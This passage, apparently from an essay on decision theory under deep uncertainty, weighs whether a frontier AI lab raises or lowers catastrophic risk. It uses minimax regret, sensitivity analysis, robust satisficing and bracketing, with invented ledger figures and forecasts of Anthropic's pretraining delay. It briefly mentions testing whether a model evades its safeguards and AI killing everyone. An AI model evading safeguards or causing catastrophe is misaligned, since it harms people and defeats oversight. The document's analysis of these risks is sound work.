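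Manski acknowledges that the method covers only listed possibilities and doesn't try to deal with those nobody has conceived. DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness relies on this gap. If an unlisted fourth channel could add or remove up to half a point, the ledger's full range would be −2.1 to +2.3. Even with both favorable assumptions, the range would be −2.1 to +0.5, and the sign would again be uncertain. The range of −90 to +10 would still hold whatever channels were discovered, because no channel can push a probability below 0% or above 100%, but it is too wide to guide a decision.

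### Choosing whether to fund the lab

Suppose a funder cares only about catastrophic risk, and the lab will exist only if the funder supports it. Decision theorists agree that the funder should discard any dominated option, one that is never better than some alternative and is sometimes worse. If the net effect ranges from −1.6 to +1.8, neither supporting the lab nor refusing is dominated, and maximality would permit either. Manski thinks no rule can prove that one undominated option is the best, and that the most anyone can claim for a choice is that it is reasonable.

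Under the maximin rule, the funder chooses the option with the best worst case. If the funder refuses, the lab changes nothing. If the funder supports it, the lab might add 1.8 points of risk, so the funder refuses. The funder would also refuse if the range were −1.6 to +0.01, because the rule doesn't account for how much good the lab might do.

This result assumes that the risk without the lab is the same in every case. Suppose instead that it depends on how hard AI is to make safe. If it is hard, the probability of catastrophe is 20.0% without the lab and 18.4% with it. If it is easier, the probability is 5.0% without the lab and 6.8% with it. The lab's effect is still either −1.6 or +1.8 points, but the worst case is now 18.4% with the lab and 20.0% without it, so maximin favors support. A cautious funder who thinks the lab helps most when the danger is greatest can therefore have a good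 reason to fund it.

Under minimax regret, the rule Manski favors, the funder chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best option would have in the same circumstances. The largest regret from supporting the lab is 1.8 points, if the lab adds that much risk, and the largest from refusing is 1.6 points, if the lab would have removed that much. If the choice is all or nothing, the funder should therefore refuse, even when the risk without the lab varies.

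If the funder can provide a fraction of full support, z, and the lab's effect is proportional to it, the largest regret from the harm is 1.8z and the largest regret from the lost benefit is 1.6(1 − z). The larger of these two figures is as small as possible when they are equal:

1.8z = 1.6(1 − z), so z = 1.6 / 3.4, or about 47%

At 47% of full support, the largest regret is about 0.85 points, roughly half the largest regret from giving either no support or full support. These figures follow from the general formulas in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022). Manski compares splitting a choice this way to not putting all your eggs in one basket.

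The table shows how the answers change with the assumptions. For maximin, it takes the risk without the lab as fixed.

| Assumptions | Range of net effect | Maximin | Minimax regret, all or nothing | Minimax regret, divisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ledger's ranges only | −1.6 to +1.8 | Refuse | Refuse | 47% support |
| C is at most 0 | −1.6 to +0.8 | Refuse | Support | 67% support |
| C is at most 0 and B at least offsets A | −1.6 to 0 | Support | Support | Full support |
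| C is at least 0 | −0.6 to +1.8 | Refuse | Refuse | 25% support |

A funder who makes both favorable assumptions has no need to choose between the rules, because refusing is then dominated.

When the choice is all or nothing, minimax regret always gives the same answer as the sign of the range's midpoint. The midpoint of −1.6 to +1.8 is +0.1, which is also the expected value if all values in each channel are equally likely. A funder who uses minimax regret to avoid inventing probabilities therefore makes the same choice as one who assumes equal probabilities. The result is just as sensitive to the ends of the range. If channel C could be as low as −1.3 instead of −1.0, the largest regret from refusing would rise to 1.9, and the rule would favor support.

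The sensitivity to the edges is a particular problem if the lab supplies the evidence. *Identification Design* (2025) proves that in a standard model of treatment effects, whoever designs the evidence can lead an all-or-nothing regret minimizer to any action, whatever the truth is. Suppose the lab has sound evidence that channel A is at most +0.7 and that channel C is at least −0.7. Someone who sees all of it gets a range of −1.3 to +1.5 and refuses. If the lab publishes only the evidence about A, all of it true, the range appears to be −1.6 to +1.5, and the same person supports the lab.

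The same paper shows that a person who can divide or randomize the choice cannot be manipulated to this degree. In the example, the selective evidence would raise their share of support only from 46% to 52%.

### Whether support can be divided

In medicine, it makes sense for a health service to give a treatment to 47% of patients, because one patient's treatment usually has little effect on another's health. Giving a lab 47% of its funding changes what kind of lab it is. If Amodei is right that influence over rivals depends largely on being at the frontier, an underfunded lab might never have much influence. It could still draw competitors into the field and train researchers who later leave to build stronger models elsewhere.

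Suppose that 47% of the money would produce 90% of the harm in the worst case but only 20% of the benefit in the best case. The largest regret would then be 1.62 points, slightly more than if the funder refused altogether. Partial support might work better if the funder could restrict it to particular work, such as safety research that the lab must publish. But that would amount to funding a different project, with its own range of effects.

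A funder could avoid the problem by using a random device with a 47% chance of selecting full support. This limits the expected regret to 0.85 points without assuming that effects are proportional to money. But as with Thornley's coin flip, the funder may see no reason to follow the result once it is known. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that laws and norms often prevent planners from dividing or randomizing a choice. In that case, minimax regret selects the option whose ideal share is above one half, so the funder refuses support because its ideal share is only 47%.

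Experiments help less when they measure something different from what the planner needs to know. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) reviews what minimax regret recommends in that situation. If the difference is small compared with the experiment's statistical error, the planner should follow the result. If it is larger, the planner should give the result less weight by randomizing, and if it is very large, the planner should choose as if there were no data. The difference is probably very large when studies of whether drivers offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously are used as evidence about frontier labs.

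*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) finds that when sample data leave the direction of an effect open, many ways of responding to the data can be equally good under minimax regret. Two funders could therefore correctly apply minimax regret to the same study, yet one might support the lab and the other might not.

### The burden of proof

Some people would reject this kind of comparison because they hold that anyone who imposes a risk on others bears the burden of proof. In their view, nobody should build a frontier lab without first showing that it won't raise risk. A wide range counts against the lab by that standard, and the imaginary lab fails because its founders can't rule out an increase of 1.8 points.

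Medical researchers often use a similar rule, keeping the existing treatment unless a trial gives strong evidence that the new one is better. By convention, they accept a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better, but a 10% to 20% chance of rejecting one that is better. Manski objects that the theory of such tests doesn't justify this asymmetry, and that the tests don't account for how much harm each mistake would do. Minimax regret weighs equal harms equally, whether they come from acting or from failing to act.

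The same objection applies to labs, because refusing to allow a lab can also raise risk. Suppose a lab has a 90% chance of cutting the probability of catastrophe by 1 percentage point and a 10% chance of adding 1 point. It fails a standard that requires 95% confidence that it reduces risk, but refusing to allow it leaves the risk 0.8 points higher in expectation than allowing it.

Who bears the burden of proof also depends on what counts as the status quo. Under a rule that favors the status quo, Anthropic's founders should not have started the company. Now that it exists, under the same rule a government should not close it without proof that closure lowers risk, and nobody can supply that proof either. Supporters of the burden of proof can avoid this by placing the burden on whoever builds the dangerous system, whether or not the company already exists.

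They would then need a moral reason for the asymmetry. A plausible one is that a lab exposes billions of people to a danger without their consent, which many people consider worse than failing to protect them from a danger someone else created. The lab in the earlier example lowers the total probability of catastrophe from 10% to 9%, with 3% of the remaining risk coming from its own systems. Its net effect is favorable, but on this view it is still accountable for the 3%.

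A person can accept some of this asymmetry without demanding proof. Suppose the funder considers a point of risk that the lab adds twice as bad as a point it fails to remove. The largest regret from supporting the lab then rises from 1.8 to 3.6, and the recommended share of support falls from 47% to about 31%. The funder has to decide how much extra weight to give to imposing a risk, and evidence about AI labs can't settle that.

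The reply that refusing can raise risk is strongest when applied to a single founder or investor, because rivals will carry on regardless. It is much weaker when applied to a government, or a group of governments, that can hold every developer to the same standard. If no company may train a dangerous model without evidence of safety, a careful company that stays out does not leave development to reckless ones. Some developers may still evade the rule or move abroad, so the case for a strict burden of proof depends partly on how well governments can enforce it.

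Such a rule should also require evidence that a lab can obtain, which excludes data from a world in which the lab never existed. A lab can test whether a particular model helps people make biological weapons or evades its safeguards, and outside experts can check the results before the model's release.

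## Sensitivity analysis and the assumptions that reverse the verdict

The example ledger's bounds, −1.6 to +1.8 points, show that the lab could raise or lower risk, but not what would have to be true for it to do either. Sensitivity analysis identifies which input would have to change, and by how much, to reverse a conclusion such as "this lab raises risk". Readers can then judge whether that change is believable. The analysis can begin from a single set of best guesses, whereas bounding requires a lowest and a highest value for every input.

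### Break-even values

The simplest method is to vary one input and hold the others at their best guesses. The value at which the verdict changes direction is that input's break-even value. The ledger's midpoints add up to +0.1, and any of the three channels can reverse that verdict by itself:

| Channel varied | Its range | Total across that range | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Speeding up AI | +0.2 to +1.0 | −0.3 to +0.5 | +0.5 |
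| B. Safety research that others use | −0.8 to −0.2 | −0.2 to +0.4 | −0.6 |
| C. Effect on rivals' conduct | −1.0 to +1.0 | −0.9 to +1.1 | −0.1 |

A change of just over 0.1 points would reverse the verdict in every row. That is about a sixth of channel B's range, an eighth of channel A's and a twentieth of channel C's, so an assessor with time to investigate only one channel should probably choose C, which concerns rivals.

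The break-even value of C depends on the other two channels, because C has to cancel whatever they add up to:

break-even C = −(A + B)

With A and B at their midpoints, the break-even effect on rivals is −0.1. If A is instead at its high end, +1.0, the lab lowers risk only if its effect on rivals is below −0.5. If A is at its low end, +0.2, the lab can make rivals' conduct worse by up to 0.3 points and still lower risk overall. In the simplified version where rivals either copy the lab's precautions (−1) or cut corners (+1), the lab lowers risk only if the probability of copying is above 55% with A at its midpoint, 75% with A at its high end, and 35% with A at its low end.

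A reader learns from the total of +0.1 only that the assessor thinks the lab slightly raises risk. A reader who disagrees with the assessor can still use the break-even values. For example, someone who thinks rivals copy careful labs two times out of three would put C at about −0.33. They would then conclude that the lab lowers risk unless channel A adds more than about 0.83 points, which is near the top of its range.

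Break-even values also show when a disagreement affects the verdict. Suppose one assessor puts C at −0.3 and another puts it at −0.6. If A and B are at their midpoints, both estimates are below the break-even value of −0.1, so the assessors agree that the lab lowers risk and don't need to settle their disagreement about rivals. If A is at its high end, the break-even value is −0.5, which lies between their estimates, so the verdict depends on who is right about rivals.

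Varying inputs one at a time can mislead when the inputs move together, as channels A and C probably do. If each 0.1-point increase in A also raises C by 0.1 points, moving A from the bottom of its range to the top takes the total from −0.7 to +0.9, twice the swing in the table.

Changing one input can also move a real forecast by 20 months. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) models how quickly AI progress speeds up as AI does more of the research. It separates two kinds of research judgment: knowing which small experiments will still work at full scale, and knowing which measured improvements have real value. The second is harder to test, so ronbodkin assumes that AI gets better at it slowly, by 0.5 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. Under that assumption, the model forecasts AI that outperforms top human experts in February 2029. If AI improves at the second kind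 as fast as at the first, by 3 standard deviations per year of such progress, the date moves to June 2027.

In other cases, a fiercely disputed input doesn't affect the decision. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* examines whether extra computing power for safety research should come only from a lab's customers or from its capability research as well. The answer depends on whether finishing the development of frontier AI would improve customers' services by more than a certain threshold. Safety research that uses computing power taken only from customers lowers a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% probability to 14%, but the threshold is the same in both cases. Two regulators who started from those different estimates could therefore agree on where the computing power should come from.

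### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they compare people who chose different treatments, because an unmeasured factor might explain the difference in their outcomes. In 2017 Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed the E-value, a measure of how strong that factor would have to be to explain the whole difference.

One of their examples is a study of infant deaths in Brazil. Babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of a respiratory infection as babies fed only breast milk. But perhaps parents who smoke are more likely to use formula, and the smoke is what harms their babies. To create a misleading result, a hidden factor has to be more common among formula-fed babies and also raise the risk of death. If it is G times as common among them and multiplies the risk by D, the most it can inflate the comparison is:

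largest inflation = (G × D) / (G + D − 1)

The E-value is the size that G and D would both need to have, if they were equal, to explain away the whole result. Setting G and D to E, and the inflation to the observed ratio R, gives:

E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

For a ratio of 3.9, the E-value is about 7.3. A hidden factor less common than that among formula-fed babies would have to be deadlier. If it were five times as common, it would have to multiply the risk of death by about 14. The lower end of the study's confidence interval was 1.8, which has an E-value of 3, so a much weaker factor could mean the study can't rule out that formula has no effect.

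The calculation can't show whether such a factor exists. But a critic who says that something else might explain the deaths now has to propose a factor roughly that strong.

Nobody can calculate an E-value for an AI lab, because there is no risk ratio to put into the formula, but an assessor can still say how large a missing effect would have to be to reverse the verdict. In this ledger, a channel missing from the list would have to lower risk by just over 0.1 points. Such a channel is easy to imagine, since channel B lowers risk by about five times that much at its midpoint. If the total had been +1.5, the missing benefit would have to be three times as large as B's midpoint, and the verdict would be much harder to overturn.

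John Ioannidis and two coauthors objected in 2019 that the E-value adds no information to the risk ratio, since the E-value rises and falls with the ratio. The objection applies even more obviously to the ledger, where a missing channel would have to be −0.1 to cancel +0.1. The restatement is still useful because it prompts people to compare the missing channel with the ones they know about.

### The AI Futures Project's estimate of a six-week delay

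A recent calculation quantifies Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei announced the delay in November 2026 and said its main purposes were to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

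The AI Futures Project put the delay into its forecasting model. Lifland reported on December 1 that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, and thought the model was slightly underestimating the delay.

The most important assumption is that Anthropic's other research and development continues during the six weeks. The forecasting model is built around effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. It estimates how much effective compute a company needs before it would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. The team originally based that estimate on the length of the coding tasks AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that nobody knows what task length corresponds to replacing programmers. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI already speeds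 up programmers.

According to ronbodkin, the AI Futures model also assumes that computing power grows by about 180% a year regardless of how fast AI progresses, and that AI's research judgment improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. The current speed of research is another uncertain input to the team's forecasts. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They warned that their modeling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

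A six-week pause can set research back by only 2 or 3 days, because researchers keep working with the models they already have. They mainly lose six weeks of help from a better model. If that model would have made their research 6% faster, to use an invented figure, they lose roughly 6% of 42 days, or about 2.5 days.

The same reasoning applies to waiting periods like Anthropic's 14-day one and the longer ones Amodei has proposed. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also runs these through the AI Futures model, with superintelligence (ASI) as the endpoint. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of limiting the share of computing power that companies use for capability research.

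| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
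| 15% cap on computing power for capability research | About a year to the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself | Larsen and Dean |

The endpoints differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable, and Lifland stresses that estimates for the longer waiting periods are highly uncertain. But the six-week delay has by far the smallest effect. Amodei argued in September that slower progress would give risk prevention time to keep up, and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but even the 60-day wait would add only about four months.

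Converting days into risk requires another assumption. At the invented rate from the RLHF example, where a year of preparation removes 1 percentage point of risk, a delay of 2.5 days removes about 0.007 points. For the pause to cancel the ledger's +0.1 through delay alone, a year would have to remove about 15 points. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely could believe that, but someone who puts its total probability at 10% could not, since there are not 15 points to remove.

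The calculation is therefore good evidence that one effect of one decision is small. Anyone who credits Anthropic with giving the world six more weeks to prepare is probably overestimating the delay by a factor of about 15. But the calculation leaves Anthropic's net effect almost entirely open. The company wanted the time for security and alignment, and if that work makes the next model even slightly safer, it could matter more than the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety.

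The pause might also lead rivals to take more care, or give them a chance to catch up. A response worth 0.01 points in either direction would outweigh the 0.007 points from the delay. Mowshowitz (2026) raises a larger problem in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, where he argues that by racing towards superintelligence while trying to set a good example, Anthropic induces others to do both. The calculation compares a world where Anthropic pauses with one where it carries on, so it can't show how fast AI would have developed if nobody had founded the company.

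### Searching for scenarios where a policy fails

Around 2000, Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organization, developed a more systematic kind of sensitivity analysis called robust decision making. It is meant for cases where the evidence is too poor to support agreed probabilities, which they call deep uncertainty. The researchers run a computer model many times with different inputs and look for patterns in the runs where a policy does badly, whereas scenario planners traditionally write two or three detailed stories about the future.

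In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) explain the method using Robalino and Lempert's study of whether governments should subsidize energy-efficient technology as well as tax carbon. Robalino and Lempert built a model in which a varied population makes decisions about energy, and those decisions change the economy and everyone's later choices. They compared a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two. They had good estimates for some inputs, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air before industrialization, but only plausible ranges for others.

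The inputs had far too many combinations to run them all, so a search algorithm picked 1,611 to represent the rest. Robalino and Lempert then identified the five inputs that mattered most to the decision, varied those and calculated each policy's regret in every resulting scenario. The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences varied and if the new technologies either became more productive at scale or appealed to people more once they had tried them.

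They also ran a break-even analysis to find how probable two conditions would have to be before the recommendation changed. The conditions were severe damage from climate change and an economy that departs from standard assumptions about learning and scale. The combined policy was preferable when both probabilities were moderate or large. The last step in the method is to search the full set of combinations for counterexamples, which analysts can use to design better policies before repeating the process.

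If each channel in the example ledger takes its low, middle or high value, there are 27 scenarios, few enough to check by hand. The lab raises risk in 14, lowers it in 12 and leaves it unchanged in one. It raises risk in all nine scenarios where channel C is at its high end and in none where C is at its low end. In the other five scenarios where it raises risk, C is zero and A is at its midpoint or above. The founders should therefore worry most about provoking their rivals.

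Suppose they redesign the lab so that it releases a model only after a rival has released an equally capable one. Rivals then have less reason to fear or imitate the lab, so the range for channel C narrows to between −0.2 and +0.2. If nothing else changes, the worst case improves from +1.8 to +1.0, but the best case worsens from −1.6 to −0.8. The sum of the midpoints is still +0.1, so someone who looks only at that figure would see no difference between the two designs.

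### Options that are good enough

People who use robust decision making often recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing an option that does well enough across many scenarios. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) proposed it in *What Makes A Good Decision?* for situations where trying to maximize expected value may be self-deceptive. They recommend deciding what outcome is good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest range of circumstances.

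Suppose the founders consider an outcome good enough if the lab adds no more than 0.5 points of risk. The original lab meets that standard in 18 of the 27 scenarios. With −0.2, 0 and +0.2 as the three values of C, the late-release lab meets it in 22, so it is the more robust design.

Mogensen and Thorstad think the best argument for robustness is that a policy that looks best under someone's best-guess probabilities might be disastrous under others that the evidence doesn't exclude. They also object that maximality lets a single odd probability assignment keep a bad option permissible. Rules based only on the most pessimistic and optimistic assignments ignore how a policy does under the moderate ones.

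But counting scenarios may implicitly assign them probabilities. If the founders choose the late-release lab because it does well in 22 scenarios instead of 18, they seem to be treating the scenarios as equally likely, which is the sort of judgment deep uncertainty was supposed to rule out. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged in an early paper on robustness that their measure was equivalent to an equal-probability rule. The count also depends on how people describe the possibilities. If the assessor splits the case where rivals copy the lab into two, one where they copy its safety tests and one where they copy its release delays, each with C at −1.0, there are 36 scenarios. The share in which the lab raises risk then falls from 52% to 39% without any new evidence. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that this worry may be answerable.

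They also ask why anyone should settle for "good enough", since it is possible to care about robustness and still optimize, for example by choosing the option that is best under the most probability assignments. Their defense of satisficing draws on approval voting, in which voters may approve of as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most approvals wins. In an example with 100 scenarios as the voters, the original lab is the best option in 40, no lab in 35 and the late-release lab in 25. The original lab wins if each scenario counts only toward its best option. But if the late-release lab is good enough in 90 scenarios and each of the others in only 60, approval voting selects the late-release lab, which seems more sensible when nobody knows which scenario is real.

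The answer still depends on what counts as good enough. If the standard is adding no more than 0.5 points of risk, refusing to found any lab always passes, because it adds nothing. RAND's researchers usually judge a policy by its regret, and refusing then fails whenever the lab would have lowered risk by more than 0.5 points. By that measure, when the only options are the original lab and no lab, founding it passes in 18 scenarios and refusing passes in 19. Mogensen and Thorstad argue against defining "good enough" in terms of regret, but many people would find it strange to call a refusal satisfactory when it leaves a large danger in place.

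There is also no long-run evidence that robust satisficing works. The tools are recent, and the effects of policies chosen with them will take decades or longer to unfold. Existing studies cover only how decision makers use and perceive the tools. Traditional methods have done badly under deep uncertainty, but as Mogensen and Thorstad point out, that doesn't favor this particular replacement. They conclude that the case for it must rest mainly on intuitions about what a good choice looks like.

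### Inputs that nobody has included

All these methods test only the inputs and relationships included in the model. Suppose rivals can train their own models on the outputs of the lab's models, which adds 0.3 points of risk, but the assessor left this out. Including it moves the break-even value of C from −0.1 to −0.4, with A and B at their midpoints. The assessor would not discover this by testing every combination of values for the three listed channels.

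The results of a sensitivity analysis also depend on which variables the model separates. The 20-month difference in ronbodkin's forecast appeared only because the model treats two kinds of research judgment separately. Someone who modeled them as one could still have varied its rate of improvement, but would not have thought to test what happens if one kind lags behind the other.

Robust decision making encourages participants to suggest new scenarios and policies between rounds of analysis, which reduces unawareness but can't remove it. Mogensen and Thorstad mention the more hopeful idea that options which do acceptably in all the scenarios people have thought of are also more likely to avoid catastrophe in the others. They are not sure they would endorse it. The idea is somewhat plausible for the late-release lab, which does well in more scenarios because rivals react to it less, and they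 would presumably react less in unforeseen ways too. It is less plausible for a lab that does well only because it has a specific safeguard against each foreseen danger.

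## Judging a lab by its foreseeable effects only

Nobody can list every effect of a frontier lab, so some people would judge it only by the effects they can predict. This can mean at least four different things. Some claim that the effects of an action fade with time, so leaving out the distant ones does no harm. Others ask a narrower question, such as whether the lab makes a catastrophe more likely in the next ten years. The other two approaches are rules for choosing what to do. The first, which we can call the firefighter reply, is to act on a clear benefit unless you find an equally clear harm. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) presents the second, called bracketing, in which you set aside the people for whom you can't tell which option is better.

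### Effects that fade with time

The philosopher G. E. Moore accepted in 1903 that an action might change the universe forever, and that we can predict its effects only a short way ahead. But he thought an action's immediate effects are large and concentrated, while its later effects are slight and spread over a wide area. Since most things that matter a great deal are concentrated, he concluded that the later effects probably won't outweigh an obvious difference in the immediate ones.

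J. J. C. Smart later compared remote effects to the furthest ripples on a pond, which fade as they spread. He openly wanted this assumption because we usually don't know whether remote consequences will be good or bad, so we can't know what to do unless we can ignore them. That difficulty isn't evidence that effects fade.

Shiller's more recent defense relies on chance, which could make effects fade. Suppose a country is either well or badly governed, and each decade has a 20% chance of switching. Replacing a bad government with a good one raises the chance of good government by 100 percentage points today. After ten years the difference is 60 points, and after a century it is about 0.6 points.

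The example works because the country can always switch back, but extinction is permanent. Suppose a lab raises the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and humanity then faces a 1% chance of extinction from other causes in every later century. After 1,000 years, the lab has still lowered the chance that anyone is alive by 0.09 percentage points. Small changes can also grow, as in Lenman's story of the bandit who spared an ancestor of Hitler.

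Some longtermists, who think the far future matters most, are hopeful because we may know which permanent events are good or bad, even if we can't predict ordinary events centuries ahead. Kollin and colleagues reply that we would also need to know which actions lead to them. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, and research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone build a bioweapon.

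*The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* (2023) argues that we can't justifiably believe any action available today will have a non-negligible positive influence on the future a billion or more years from now. One of its arguments is that an action might have infinitely many unpredictable good and bad effects, which would swamp any finite effect in expectation. The conclusion is easy to confuse with Moore's, but Moore and Smart thought distant effects became too small to matter, whereas on this view they could be enormous.

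If an action's effects fade over time, we can leave the distant ones out when estimating its total effect. This helps very little with estimating a lab's net effect on catastrophic risk, because the disputed effects, such as speeding up AI or provoking rivals, would occur within months or years.

### Narrowing the outcome

An assessor who considers only the next ten years doesn't need a theory of the distant future, or a view on whether a future run by humans would be better than one run by AI. Karnofsky accepted better odds for AI safety projects when Wiblin similarly shortened the time horizon. In ten years people will also know whether a catastrophe has happened, though they won't know whether it would have happened without the lab.

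But a near-term effect can still be hard to foresee. Kollin and colleagues point out that we can be more clueless about an earlier effect than a later one. In the example ledger, channel C, which covers rivals' reactions, is the least predictable, even though rivals may react to a new model within weeks. If all three channels take effect within ten years, the range for the net effect is still −1.6 to +1.8 points.

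Counting only effects before a deadline can also reverse the verdict. Suppose the probability of catastrophe without the lab is 3% in the first ten years and another 6% afterwards. With the lab, it is 4% in the first ten years and another 3% afterwards, because the lab speeds up AI but its safety research eventually reduces risk. The lab then raises ten-year risk by 1 point and lowers total risk by 2 points. A ten-year deadline would also give a lab full credit for preventing a disaster that it only postponed from year nine to year eleven.

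A ten-year estimate is therefore a good answer to a question about those ten years. Anyone who uses it to decide whether the lab should exist also needs an argument for ignoring later deaths.

The assessor could instead narrow the kinds of harm that count. Some philosophers think we have reason to make people happy but no comparable reason to create happy people. On that view, an assessor can count harm to whoever will exist and ignore the loss of people who never will. The assessor then doesn't have to value vast future populations, but the view implies that nobody would be wronged if humanity freely chose to have no more children. Narrowing harm in this way makes little difference to the direction of a lab's effect, because an AI catastrophe would kill or harm people already alive.

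### The firefighter reply

MichaelStJules (2021), in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?*, raised the possibility that safety work could increase s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. If an AI with no interest in conscious beings killed everyone, there might be nobody left to suffer, so work that prevents extinction could also preserve futures that contain enormous suffering.

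Someone replied that any action could backfire in some unknown way, and that a firefighter aiming a hose at a burning wall doesn't stop to worry about this. On this view, if a project has a clear, specific and strong benefit, we should search hard for a comparably clear, specific and strong harm, and go ahead if we don't find one. The example given was research into what happens if a cosmic ray flips a bit in a computer's memory, or if a programmer accidentally reverses a sign, as happened when OpenAI was training GPT-2. Understanding such errors seems helpful, and it is hard to see how it would do harm.

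Judging actions only by their foreseeable effects is a sensible rule for many decisions. Without it, anyone could block any project by saying it might have unknown consequences. The rule also requires people to look for harms, so it doesn't excuse carelessness.

MichaelStJules thought most AI safety work is different because there are serious arguments on both sides. The two eventually found that they disagreed about how much safety research is as plainly harmless as the cosmic ray example. The person who proposed the rule thought most technical research is, while MichaelStJules thought very little is. MichaelStJules also quoted Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who usually found that an AI-related project was nearly as likely to do harm as good. But Muehlhauser worked mainly on governance, where the harms may be easier to see.

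*A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* includes several fairly specific harms of this kind. For example, policies that centralize control of AI could make authoritarian rule more likely, and policies that spread control could make misuse more likely. Another is risk compensation, the subject of *Notes on risk compensation*. It affects the outcome safety researchers are trying to improve.

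For a whole lab, a comparable harm is easy to find. Speeding up AI is about as clear an effect as producing safety research, and in the example ledger its midpoint is slightly larger. The rule is more useful for a narrow choice, such as whether to fix a flaw that would let thieves copy a model's weights.

Even when judging a lab only by its foreseeable effects, people can disagree about which effect is the clear, direct one. A supporter might describe Anthropic as a safety organization that speeds up AI as a side effect, while a critic might describe it as an AI company that does some safety research. Each description puts the burden of proof on the other side.

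The rule can also go wrong when there are many vague harms. Suppose a project clearly lowers risk by 0.1 points, but has ten doubtful side effects that each add 0.02 points in expectation. None is as clear or as large as the benefit, so the rule favors the project even though it raises expected risk by 0.1 points overall.

Firefighters can also rely on a long track record, which founders of frontier labs lack. A person can use the firefighter reply to decide when to stop looking for objections and act, but not to estimate how likely the action is to help.

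### How bracketing works

In Mogensen's example, a donor can't tell whether funding bednets or granting wishes to sick children would do more good overall, because the bednets' effects on the far future could be good or bad. Many people still feel that the donor should fund the bednets. Kollin, DiGiovanni and their colleagues turn that feeling into a formal rule.

Bracketing starts with a list of beneficiaries, meaning everyone whose welfare the choice might affect. The donor represents their beliefs with a set of probabilities. If one option is better for a beneficiary under some of those probabilities and worse under others, the donor is clueless about what is best for that beneficiary. In bottom-up bracketing, the donor sets aside every such beneficiary and adds up the expected welfare of the others.

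The table simplifies the donor's choice by treating the whole future as one beneficiary.

| Option | Child at risk of malaria | Child with a wish | Future if resources run out | Future if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

Suppose the probability that resources run out is 0.3 if the donor grants the wish, and somewhere between 0.1 and 0.8 if the donor buys bednets. The future is then worth 5 in expectation with the wish and anything from −70 to +35 with the bednets. The donor sets the future aside and compares the two children, 10 against 1, which favors the bednets. (Kollin and colleagues start the range at 0.3 instead of 0.1. With their figure the bednets could never be better for the future than the wish, so the donor would not actually be clueless about it.)

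Another of their cases shows a serious flaw in bottom-up bracketing. In it, a storm will hit either the north or the south coast, and officials have no idea which is more likely. They must choose between two relief plans.

| Plan and storm | Ann | Ben | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X, north | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Plan X, south | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Plan Y, north | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Plan Y, south | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

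Plan X is better for Ann wherever the storm goes. Which plan is better for Ben or Cara depends on which coast the storm hits, so the officials ignore the effects on both of them and choose Plan X. But Plan Y does more good in total whichever coast the storm hits. Choosing Plan X therefore violates statewise dominance, the principle that we should not choose an option if another does better in every state of the world.

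Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer top-down bracketing. The officials look for groups of beneficiaries for whom, taken together, one plan is clearly better or the plans are equally good. Each group must be so large that adding anyone else would make the comparison unclear. The officials prefer a plan if it is better for at least one of these groups and the alternative is better for none. Here the comparison is clear for all three people together, so the officials choose Plan Y. In the donation case, the largest such group is the two children, so the donor still buys the bednets.

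Top-down bracketing can also give an odd result, favoring one plan for each of two separate groups but the other plan for everyone together. If a fourth person, Dan, gets 1 from Plan X and nothing from Plan Y, the officials would choose Plan X when considering only Ann and Ben, or only Cara and Dan. For all four together, they would choose Plan Y, by 20 to 12. Kollin and colleagues accept this because Ben and Cara together provide a strong reason for Plan Y that neither provides alone.

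Someone could still defend the bottom-up version by arguing that people matter individually. Ann can object to Plan Y, but neither Ben nor Cara can say which plan is better for them. This argument is reasonable if officials owe each person a justification, but less convincing for someone who wants to do the most good and knows that Plan Y will do more.

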